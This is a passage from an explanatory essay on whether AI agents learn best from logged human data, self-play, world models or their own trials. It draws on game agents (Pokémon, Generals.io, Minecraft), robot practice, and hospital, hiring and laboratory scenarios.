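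Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by self-play, discovered strategies that changed how people play. The chess clones described earlier could only pick moves that some players already favoured. But Silver and Sutton concede that agents of AlphaZero's generation never progressed from simulation to reality. They succeeded at closed problems with one precisely defined reward, whereas most real problems are open-ended and have many goals that are hard to define.

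### Pokémon: human battles first, then self-play

Competitive Pokémon allows a more detailed comparison, because researchers have trained agents on human games alone and then on a mix of human games and the agents' own. Each player brings a team of six creatures. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose either to attack with one of four moves or to swap in another creature. Luck affects the attacks, and in older versions of the game neither player knows the other's full team at the start.

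In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) built their log from Pokémon Showdown, a website with thousands of daily players. The site records battles from a spectator's view, which leaves out what each player knew about their own team. The researchers inferred the missing details from the rest of the battle and from statistics on the teams people use, and they discarded battles they couldn't reconstruct. This left 475,000 battles going back to 2014. Each battle provides one episode per player, so the log has about 950,000 episodes, with about 38 million decisions in total.

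The researchers trained networks with up to 200 million parameters on this log. Some networks cloned every action. Others estimated values with the Bellman update, then either copied only the actions that looked better than average or gave more weight to actions with a larger advantage. The reward was mostly for winning, with small additions for damage dealt and health recovered. None of the agents searched through future moves. In matches against other programs, the agents that learned from results did clearly better than the clones, and it made little difference whether they filtered the actions or weighted them.

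The largest agent trained on the log alone then played people anonymously in ranked battles. The website estimates each player's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The agent's was between 41% and 58%, depending on which of four versions of the game it played, while the best human players score between 74% and 90%. So offline learning produced a roughly average player from a log that included much better ones.

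Something other than the skill of the players in the log was probably holding this agent back. The guarantee for pessimistic learners implies that, with enough data, an agent should do nearly as well as the best player who supplied a sizable share of the log, and this agent fell far short of that. Possible causes include wrong guesses about hidden teams and too few battles to cover the enormous number of situations. Small errors can also build up. Grigsby and colleagues saw their agents start making senseless decisions in some long battles, particularly against rare teams or unusual strategies.

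To get more data, the researchers had many versions of their agents play each other on a private copy of the website. The agents used deliberately unusual teams so that a network trained on these games could distinguish them from battles against people. The dataset grew from 950,000 episodes to about 5 million. The final agent had a 64% to 80% chance of beating a random opponent, which put it in the top 10% of active accounts, and it briefly ranked 31st in the world in the oldest version of the game.

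Self-play explains only part of the improvement, because the final agent also trained on 50,000 newer human battles and estimated values more accurately. But an earlier agent without those two changes had already peaked at 46th place, so self-play must have contributed a good deal, although even the best agent didn't beat the best human players.

### Whether practice data must improve with the agent

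These battles only partly support the idea that an agent needs ever-better data. According to Grigsby and colleagues, most decisions in the final dataset were at a beginner or intermediate human level, yet the agent trained on them reached the top tenth. It can't have done so just by copying stronger play. The self-play games more likely helped by showing what happens when a player makes moves or uses teams that people rarely choose. An agent can benefit from its own experience in this way even when that experience is mediocre.

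In another experiment, they let one agent play recent versions of itself using realistic human teams, then trained it further on those games. It became much better at beating its former self, but its results against people improved in only some versions of the game. Recordings of its battles suggested that it was treating human opponents as if they were copies of itself. Self-play produces accurate data about the rules of a game, but its data about opponents are accurate only to the extent that the agent plays like the people it will face.

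*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby et al., 2026) describes a later competition, held in 2025, that attracted more than 100 teams. PA-Agent, which won the tournament for the oldest version of the game, at first learned only from human battles. Over six rounds, its team replaced most of these with games between its own models, cutting the human share of the data from 100% to 10% to keep low-quality decisions from interfering with training. This fits the claim that logged human games become less useful as an agent gets stronger. However, the team also improved its choice of creatures by running tournaments between possible line-ups, so the change in data may not be the only reason PA-Agent won.

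A card game provides a small but more direct test. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared agents trained against their current selves, older versions of themselves, or a fixed program. The table shows win rates in three tests for agents trained with one of the paper's learning methods.

| Opponent during training | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
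| Current self | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Fixed program | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |
| Older versions | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |

Agents did best when trained against opponents that improved along with them, as Silver and Sutton would expect, but they led agents trained against a fixed opponent by only about three percentage points. The paper suggests that a variety of older opponents might help more in longer training. Because all these agents kept playing new games, the experiment shows the value of a better opponent but doesn't measure how quickly an agent would run out of things to learn from a fixed log.

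More practice has also brought diminishing returns. By the time of the competition, the group behind the original Pokémon agents had a dataset of more than 20 million battles. Karten and colleagues estimate the chances of beating a random human opponent for Grigsby and colleagues' final agent and for Kakuna, the group's best agent at the end of 2025. Across the four older versions of the game, the chances rose from 77% to 82% and from 68% to 70% in two, and fell from 64% to 63% and from 66% to 64% in the others. In a newer version that the group had only recently added, they rose from 50% to 64% to 71% over three successive agents within months, though the last agent was also a larger network. The agents' own experience was plentiful and easy to generate, but the group still describes its strongest agents as "less than superhuman".

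### Starting with and without human games

An agent for the online strategy game Generals.io became superhuman without learning from any human games. In the game, two players expand across a grid that they can only partly see, and each tries to capture the other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) started with a randomly initialised network that played only against its current self, as described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. The only reward was for winning or losing, given at the end of each game. An untrained player almost never captures a base at the normal distance, so the researchers first placed the bases two to six squares apart and then moved them to the normal distance in stages.

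After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent spent two months on the game's public ladder. It came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also won 189 games to 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever, and 32 to 18 against the other top-rated human. This meets the strict standard of beating the best individual, over far more games than most such claims are based on.

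Two of the same researchers had built its predecessor, which started by cloning experts' games. That agent then practised against several versions of itself, with extra rewards for partial progress, and reached the ladder's top 25. The new agent beat it in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure. But the new agent also had far more practice available, so its wins don't show that the human games held the older one back. The new agent's simulator ran about 78 times as fast on the same processor, and thousands of times as fast on a graphics processor.

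In one experiment, Straka and colleagues trained some agents with extra rewards designed by people and others with the win-or-lose reward alone. The agents with the extra rewards were 150 rating points ahead after 24 hours, but only 90 points ahead after 48. Training agents to imitate human games might likewise speed up early learning without limiting the final result, but this is a guess, because the experiment varied the reward and not the use of human games.

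In *PokaiTrainer*, Yu (2026) made a more controlled comparison in the official doubles format of Pokémon, where each side has two creatures in play at once. The agent began by cloning human play from 122,804 battles, then trained through 32 rounds of self-play. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations using an exact model of the rules. The original clone, using the same search, won 19.5% of its games against the final agent, so most of the difference must come from what the network learned in self-play.

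But Yu never trained an agent from scratch, so the effect of the cloned start is unknown. The agent also relied on other human knowledge, since it practised with 663 teams designed by people and used statistics on human teams to guess what opponents were hiding. It played well against people but was not superhuman. It won 89 of 150 best-of-three sets and settled at a rating of 1350 to 1400, against opponents who averaged about 1320. Eight more rounds of self-play brought no measurable gain. A slower, deeper search beat the standard version in 59.6% of games between the two but was not clearly better against humans. As in the earlier Pokémon experiments, gains against copies of the agent were larger than gains against people.

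The head start can also come from a language model. In another part of the PokéAgent competition, agents raced through the opening of a Pokémon adventure game. The winning entrant, Heatz, had a language model write short programs that could complete each stage. A network learned to copy these programs, then improved by playing, finding shorter routes and ways around unnecessary battles, none of which had been programmed. It finished in about 40 minutes, compared with 82 minutes for average human players and 18 for the fastest human.

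### Practice inside a learned model

The strongest opposing case comes from the video game Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of tools, find iron and dig deep underground. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to learn to get diamonds from recorded play alone, without acting in the real game during training.

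*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes how Dreamer 4 was trained. The developers first trained a world model, a network that predicts what will appear on the screen after each action. They used about 2,500 hours of video of people playing, along with the players' keyboard and mouse actions. Next, they trained a policy to copy the players. The policy then practised inside the world model, which served as a simulator. The recordings contained no rewards, so the developers trained reward functions on other information stored with the videos.

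This imagined practice produced better results than cloning, making the agent more reliable and faster at reaching its goals. Dreamer 4 also far outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent trained on recordings, while using 100 times less data. Needing so much less data can make the existing supply last much longer, which weakens the argument that progress from recordings will soon stop because human data is running out.

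This is probably partly because the policy learns to recover from the mistakes that make behavior-cloned agents fail at long tasks. Inside the world model, it can enter situations missing from the logs many times and learn how to get back. No person needs to have demonstrated the recovery, as long as the model correctly predicts the result of each attempt.

In imagined practice, the policy chooses its own actions, as it would in a real game, but a network trained on the log predicts the results. As in the two-worlds argument, worlds that produce the same log would also produce the same world model and so the same policy. Imagined practice therefore adds no new facts about the world. Like the Bellman update, it computes what the log implies, though it may work much better than that update when situations are as complicated as a video image.

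A policy that practised on a million imagined jobs, in a world model trained on the repair log, would discover the 85% routine. But the log contains no controller resets. If the world model wrongly predicted that resets nearly always work, the policy would learn to reset the controller whenever it found a fault. More imagined practice would reinforce this mistake, while even one real reset would provide new evidence about whether resets work.

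Silver and Sutton recommend world models too, but they want the agent to keep correcting the model as it interacts with the world. Dreamer 4 had no such corrections during training. It succeeded because the recordings covered a wide enough range of situations for the model to be accurate where it mattered. By contrast, a simulator that programmers write from the true rules contains facts that may not appear in any log, so practicing in it can show an agent what happens after a move that nobody has ever recorded.

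Dreamer 4 is therefore good evidence that an agent can do much better than cloning without acting in the game. It is weaker evidence that an agent can outperform the people in the log, because people can get diamonds too. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which describes the previous version of Dreamer, reports that experienced players need about 20 minutes to get one. That earlier agent learned to find diamonds by acting in the game, without any human data, and every trained copy found them within 100 million steps. Both agents found diamonds, but their designs differ too much for the results to show which source of data is better.

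### What else differs between these agents

The agents in these comparisons differ in more than where their data came from.

| Agent | Human games in training | Games of its own | Searches before moving | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, log only | 475,000 | None | No | 41–58% against a random opponent |
| Pokémon, with self-play | About 525,000 | About 4 million episodes | No | 64–80% against a random opponent |
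| PokaiTrainer (Pokémon doubles) | 122,804 | 32 rounds | Yes | Won 59% of 150 sets |
| Foul Play (Pokémon) | None, but uses data on human teams | None | Yes | Over 80% against a random opponent |
| Generals.io, 2025 | Expert games | Yes | No | Top 25 |
| Generals.io, 2026 | None | Seven days of play | No | First |

Search can matter more than the source of the training data. Foul Play simulates possible moves many turns ahead, scores the outcomes with a hand-written formula and uses data on human teams to guess what the opponent is hiding. It didn't learn to play from anyone's games, but it won the PokéAgent tournament for the newest version of the game, beating a trained agent 50 games to 14 in the final. In Yu's tests, a program that looked one turn ahead and used a simple count of each side's strength won 71% of its games against trained networks that didn't search. A comparison between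 a self-play agent that searches and a log-trained agent that doesn't would therefore mostly measure the effect of search.

Search also makes the two kinds of agent harder to distinguish. A program that tries out moves in a simulator before choosing one gathers a little experience of its own on every turn, even if its network was trained only on logs. Search requires a simulator accurate enough to trust, so a claim that a log-trained agent beat people may depend on a simulator that an organisation doesn't have.

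The agents also differ in computing power, which is hard to separate from the amount of practice. Yu's whole run used roughly 250 hours of graphics-processor time for self-play, which Yu estimates is 100 to 1,000 times less than the famous game-playing systems that inspired it used. Its progress may therefore have stopped because it had too little computing power. The same caution applies to agents trained on logs, because a small network may fail to learn what a log contains.

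A cleaner test would train four agents with the same network, search and amount of computation. One would clone the human log, another would learn offline from the log's results, a third would start with the log and continue through self-play, and the fourth would use only self-play. None of the studies in the table trained all four agents. Grigsby and colleagues came closest to isolating the benefit of adding self-play to offline learning, while Yu measured what self-play adds to a clone. Neither study shows how the same agent would have done without human games.

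Self-play in an exact simulator is far more informative than practice usually is. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in their simulator, and it matched the live game on every square at every turn. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) used the actual code of a single-player card game, so its agents could return to an exact earlier moment and try again. A doctor can't return a patient to an earlier condition to test another drug. Even with this advantage, the card-game agents won only 8.1% of games across five characters at a high difficulty setting, and programs that search still did better.

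Games can also be simulated very quickly. The Generals.io simulator ran 42.8 million turns per second at its peak, with random moves. Self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average, so this is nearly 59,000 games a second. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience can't be sped up this way, because an agent has to wait for its actions to take effect. A repair shop that handled 20 machines a day would need about eight years to complete as many jobs as the simulator can play games in one second.

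## Decide when an agent in open-ended work must act for itself

Eight years of repairs would matter less if the agent could learn what it needed from just a few. In open-ended work, where nobody can list the possible actions in advance, how much experience an agent needs and what it takes to get that experience depend on several conveniences that games provide but most jobs don't.

### What games provide and most work doesn't

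A Pokémon player chooses each turn from at most nine options, four attacks and five swaps, so an analyst can list them all and count how often each one occurs in the log. A repair technician can do anything the tools and parts permit. If nobody has thought of an action, the coverage table has no row for it and won't show that it is missing from the log. Each new idea also needs its own trials. Estimating one repair's success rate to within 10 percentage points takes 185 trials, as given earlier, so testing 100 candidate repairs would take 18,500 jobs, or about two and a half years at 20 machines a day.

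Mistakes also do less harm in games. A bad move in self-play wastes a little electricity, but a bad repair can ruin a machine and a bad prescription can kill someone. People avoid actions that they expect to go badly, so a log often has the least data where mistakes do the most harm, which is also where experimenting to fill the gaps is riskiest.

Programmers can use an exact simulator to fill any gap in a log of games, but nobody can write down the complete rules of a hospital ward. A simulator of a ward is partly guesswork, or a model trained on the ward's log, with the same gaps. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI for robots and other machines, warns that a policy may exploit errors in such a model, inflating the estimates of its results. The agent can then seem to improve in the simulator while getting worse in reality, and only real trials will expose the difference.

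A game's result arrives within minutes, but a decision judged by an employee's first review might take six months to produce a result. At that pace, the 32 rounds of practice that PokaiTrainer went through would take 16 years. Slow results also weaken coverage, because the newest decisions in the log have no outcomes yet. Organisations sometimes use an early sign of success instead, such as a patient's blood pressure the next morning, but the agent then learns to improve that sign, which may not improve the outcome.

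A chess game from 1950 still shows correctly where each move leads because the rules haven't changed, but a repair log loses much of its value when the manufacturer redesigns a part. If half the machines now have a new controller, a log of 100,000 jobs on the old one may contain almost nothing relevant to those machines. The agent's own experience goes out of date in the same way, so the organisation has to keep paying for new trials.

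### How many trials are enough

Some questions take only a few trials to answer. In the two-worlds argument, a controller reset fixes either 97% or 5% of machines with a known fault, and no amount of logged data can show which. Suppose the shop resets the next three such machines and adopts the reset if it fixes at least two. This rule gives the right answer more than 99% of the time in either world. If resets rarely work, the shop loses about two and a half repairs during the trials, even if nobody goes back to replace the units. If resets usually work, the shop gains 6.3 repairs in every 100 later jobs.

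Small improvements are much harder to detect. If a new way of fitting the replacement unit might raise its success rate from 90% to 93%, testing it would take about 1,350 machines in each group, by the earlier formula for randomised trials. Being able to repeat trials quickly therefore matters most once an agent has found the big improvements. A game agent can then play another million games, but a repair agent would need months to test each small change.

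### A procedure for choosing

Someone has to try a new action before anyone can know how it turns out, but that someone doesn't have to be the agent. If Anna resets three controllers, the shop learns as much about resets as it would if the agent had reset them.

An agent must act for itself when it needs to learn about itself. A log of skilled technicians' work doesn't contain the situations a clumsy robot gets into, and people can't demonstrate exactly how to move a body that differs from theirs. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview with the two AI researchers, Javed says that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he would make a very different sound. Each speaker therefore has to find the right movements by trying.

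An organisation can work through the decision in this order:

1. If people handled similar cases differently and the log records the results, learn from the log. This needs no new trials, and the best covered policy may be good enough.
2. If the aim is a method that nobody has tried, or the best covered policy falls short, plan for someone to try something new.
3. If a trial could do serious harm or takes a long time to produce a result, have people run it as a planned experiment and add the results to the log.
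4. If trials are cheap, reversible and quick to score, let the agent make them within fixed limits, and test each new version before using it more widely.

Starting with the log also leaves fewer machines broken during later trials. An agent that chose tests and repairs at random in the shop would fix 61.5% of machines. Over 1,000 practice jobs, it would leave 235 more machines broken than an agent that started from the 85% routine.

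### Robots that practise

Robots provide good evidence of what an agent can gain from its own attempts after learning from people. *π⋆0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained robot arms to fold laundry, make espresso on a commercial machine and assemble cardboard boxes. The company started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then trained it further on demonstrations of each task. The robots then attempted the task. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert operator sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

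A second network learned to predict how many steps remained before success, with failure counted as a very long delay. The researchers used its predictions to calculate each action's advantage, and labelled the action "positive" if the advantage was above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. They always labelled human corrections "positive". The robot's model trained on all this labelled data, including the failures. When the robot was in use, the researchers gave the model the label "positive", so it produced the kind of action that had led to progress. This resembles asking a sequence model for a success, except that the label applies to each action instead of the whole episode, so a good step in a failed attempt can still count as good.

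Compared with training the same model only on demonstrations of the task, practice more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts with no human corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. On boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an operator ready to correct the robot. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level after the second. In a narrower test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the demonstration-trained model often failed. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

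These numbers are tiny next to the millions of games that self-play agents need. The robots could already do the tasks, and practice mainly removed their own errors and delays, which no human demonstration could have contained. But Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore very little. The robots find new solutions only through human corrections and random variation in their movements, so the results are weak evidence that practice would lead them to a method nobody had thought of. The main comparisons are also between versions of the robot, so they don't show that the robots beat the people who demonstrated the tasks.

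How the robots learned from the attempts also mattered. Amin and colleagues tried two other training methods on the same data, one of which weights actions by their advantage, and neither came close to the same output. People still had to score the attempts, correct some of them and reset the scene for the next one, so an organisation that expects its agent to teach itself should include these people's wages in the cost.

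Each round of this training is offline learning. The robots collect a batch of attempts, the researchers retrain the model on everything collected so far, and the new version collects the next batch. *Physical AI* points out that this leaves time to test each version independently before the next round. An agent can therefore learn from its own experience while still training on a log, because its attempts can be added to the log.

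### Short practice after offline training

A little practice doesn't always improve an agent, and it can make the agent worse. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) consider a developer who has trained several candidate policies on a log and can run only a limited number of real episodes. Off-policy evaluation is often too unreliable to identify the best candidate. When the candidates were trained further on a simulated swimming robot, some improved, some stalled, and some improved before getting worse. Even with the same algorithm and settings, the outcome could depend on the random starting point, so one successful training run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

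The developer can use each real episode to measure a candidate or to improve it, and the proposed method does both. It fits a straight line to each candidate's recent scores, uses the line to predict the candidate's score after more training, and adds a margin for uncertainty. It then trains the candidate with the highest total, and switches when another candidate's total becomes higher. Bozkurt and colleagues report that this consistently outperformed existing approaches, including training a single candidate or dividing the episodes equally, on simulated navigation, control and robot-movement tasks.

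A small example from the paper shows why the remaining budget matters. Suppose a developer has three rounds of training left and will keep the best policy found. A safe option has a 90% chance of producing a policy worth 1 point, and otherwise produces one worth 0. A risky option has a 10% chance of producing a policy worth 3 points and a 10% chance of producing one worth 2, and otherwise produces one worth 0. The risky option averages only 0.5 points, but trying it first is the best plan by a small margin, because two rounds remain to get the safe point. If the developer had only two rounds left to begin with, it would be better to start with the safe option.

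This reasoning assumes that a bad round does no harm beyond the lost opportunity. That is true in a simulator, where the developer can discard a bad policy, but not in a hospital, because patients have already received the treatment.

### Helping people demonstrate what they can't do alone

People can sometimes add new actions to a log without leaving the agent to experiment on its own. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose three robot tasks that skilled operators almost always failed when controlling the robot through a virtual-reality headset. The tasks were carrying a plate of eight round tomatoes without spilling them, passing a marker between the robot's hands and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass held by a robotic hand.

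The operators couldn't do the tasks, but they could say what went wrong, such as the plate tilting. The researchers' system, GLIDE, uses an AI coding agent to write software that tries to prevent likely failures by adjusting the operator's commands before they reach the robot. On the plate task, the software limits the height difference between the two grippers. After every ten attempts, the coding agent studied the recordings and revised the software. In nine of the ten attempts in one round of the marker task, the robot got the marker upright and then knocked it over while letting go, so the revised software made the robot hold still as it opened its fingers and then withdraw straight up.

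| Successful attempts | Plate | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Operator with limits written by an expert | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Operator with GLIDE | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Trained robot with GLIDE | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Trained robot without GLIDE | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The robot learned by cloning both successful and failed attempts that operators had made with GLIDE's help. It far outperformed the operators working alone, and on two of the tasks it did so even after the researchers removed GLIDE. It didn't outperform the same operators using GLIDE, so whether it exceeded human performance depends on whether the comparison is with assisted or unassisted operators. A robot trained on unassisted demonstrations never succeeded, and running GLIDE while it worked raised its success rates only to 20%, 20% and 0%. GLIDE therefore helped by changing the logged attempts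 as well as by correcting the robot's movements.

Each figure comes from ten attempts, so a success rate of 70% could reflect a true rate of about 35% to 93%. The GLIDE figures for operators also come from the best of three rounds, which favours lucky rounds. Song and colleagues recorded 60 more attempts with the final wine software for training, and only 30 succeeded, though they may have collected failures on purpose. Even so, chance can't explain such a large increase from almost no successes. An organisation whose staff can't yet perform an action well may get further by giving them better tools than by letting an agent learn the action from scratch.

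### Whether a simulator can do the trying

Advocates of learning from experience disagree about where the experience should come from. David Silver, Sutton's co-author, has founded Ineffable Intelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April and is committed to reinforcement learning. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes a planned system that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining.

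Simulation is a large part of the plan. The chip company NVIDIA, which is designing a training system with Ineffable, expects AI to move "beyond human data toward models that learn through simulation and experience". The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes world models as the core of Silver's vision.

Sutton has started a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Javed. In the interview published by Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that the world is infinitely complex and that "any simulation of it is microscopic". A simulator can't reproduce what other people are thinking, for example, or how a particular robot's motors will wear. The interviewer objects that several self-driving car companies trained their systems mostly in simulation and got good results. Javed replies that this took many engineers, who probably had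 to find and correct each mismatch between the simulator and the road. He wants agents to build their own simulators from experience, so that the agents can correct them when a prediction fails.

Both sides want agents to predict the results of their actions and plan with those predictions. They disagree about how far an agent can get in a world that people have built for it. The answer probably depends on the field. Sutton himself says people already know the model in Go and mathematics, so they can build an exact simulator. For an untested alloy, a simulator can return only its programmers' guess or a prediction from existing data.

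Physical work mixes both. Engineers can calculate how a robot's arm will swing much more accurately than how a wet towel will fold. *Physical AI* concludes that learned world models are useful for comparing candidate policies, predicting risks and producing extra training data, but can't replace real-world measurements. An organisation can therefore let an agent practise in a simulator and use a smaller number of real trials to check the actions the agent's plan depends on most.

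### A hospital ward

The ward should begin with its log if its doctors treat similar patients differently, because if they all follow one protocol, the log contains no alternative treatments to compare. Even when doctors differ, it may be for reasons the log doesn't record, as the earlier evaluations of medical agents showed.

A planned experiment by the doctors can help with both problems. Suppose the ward treats 600 patients a year with a certain condition, and doctors start a drug early in 5% of them, or 30 patients. For a policy that always starts it early, the coverage ratio C is 20. Now suppose both timings are medically acceptable and a lottery assigns a fifth of the patients to an early start. Doctors still start the drug early in 5% of the rest, so 144 patients a year get it early and C falls to 4.2. Assessing the policy equally well then takes only about a fifth as many logged patients.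 The lottery also prevents doctors' unrecorded reasons from distorting the comparison between the patients it selects and those it doesn't. The vasopressin trial described earlier does something similar by switching whole hospitals between two thresholds.

The agent doesn't need to prescribe anything for this, because the doctors try the treatments and the agent learns from the larger log. A drug that nobody on the ward has used before needs an ordinary clinical trial, and having an agent prescribe it would add risk without improving the evidence. The agent could reasonably experiment by itself with low-risk choices that show results the same day, such as the order of routine tasks on a screen.

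### A hiring office

An interview is a much less risky trial than a treatment, and hiring offices hold large logs of interviews. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used 88,666 applications for business and data-analysis jobs at a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without an interview, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms. One estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The other added a bonus that grew with the uncertainty of the estimate, so it favoured promising applicants unlike those the company already knew about. This reverses pessimism, which subtracts a penalty for thin evidence. In the repair log, adding that penalty gives the loose-cable remedy a score of 196.9% and replacement 100.6%,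 so an optimistic agent would try the cable next. An agent that follows these scores tries actions it knows little about, though the scores aren't realistic success rates. The bonus shrinks as results come in.

| Who chooses the interviews | Hires per 100 interviews | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10 | 9.4% |
| Algorithm using its best estimate | 32 | 4.2% |
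| Algorithm with a bonus for uncertainty | 27 | 24.3% |

Most of the gain in hires came without deliberate exploration. The algorithm that used only its best estimates produced five more hires per 100 interviews than the one that explored. The exploring algorithm gave far more interviews to groups the company rarely hired, and it still produced many more hires than the recruiters did. Exploration could also improve hiring later if it finds good applicants whom the other algorithm would keep screening out.

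The figures for the algorithms are off-policy estimates, because the company never used either one. Li and colleagues reweighted the results of real interviews, assuming that the data included all the important information the recruiters had. That assumption is more plausible here than in medicine, because the recruiters saw only the applications. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters had been using important information missing from the data, the strict ones should have picked better applicants.

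The data also limited the exploring algorithm, because it could learn the result for an applicant it selected only if the recruiters had interviewed that person too. The study is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can use records of human decisions to beat recruiters, but weaker evidence about what an algorithm would gain by choosing who was actually interviewed. Li and colleagues say the ideal test would randomly assign the screening method.

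A hiring office could start with the log-trained algorithm and reserve one interview in ten for the applicants whose outcomes it predicts with the least certainty. Even if none of those interviews led to a hire, the estimated yield would fall only from 32 to about 29 hires per 100 interviews.

In this study, success means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so the algorithms learned to predict the company's later decisions. For a small group of employees with performance ratings and promotion records, the algorithms' scores seemed to predict how well people did on the job better than a model of the recruiters' choices did, but Li and colleagues treat this as only suggestive. Interviews can't show whether the company's interviewers reject people who would have done well, so to find out, the company would have to hire some of the applicants they reject.

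### A research laboratory

A laboratory usually wants something that nobody has made or tried, so its log can't show whether a new candidate will work. But a model trained on the log can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose that one in 100 untested materials meets a target and the laboratory can make five a week. It will need 20 weeks on average to find one. If the model triples the success rate, the average falls to just under seven weeks. The laboratory has to record its failures too, because a model trained only on successes can't learn which materials to avoid.

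People can carry out these experiments, but if scientists approve only the suggestions that make sense to them, the log will stay centered on human ideas. Silver and Sutton describe the same limit for human ratings. The laboratory can avoid this by letting the agent choose some experiments, subject to safety checks, even when the scientists expect them to fail.

Randomly assigning either the agent or the scientists to choose each experiment would also show who chooses better. To detect a difference between success rates of 1% and 3%, the laboratory would need about 760 experiments in each group, which would take nearly six years at a total of five a week. A laboratory running 500 experiments a day on computers would finish in just over three days.
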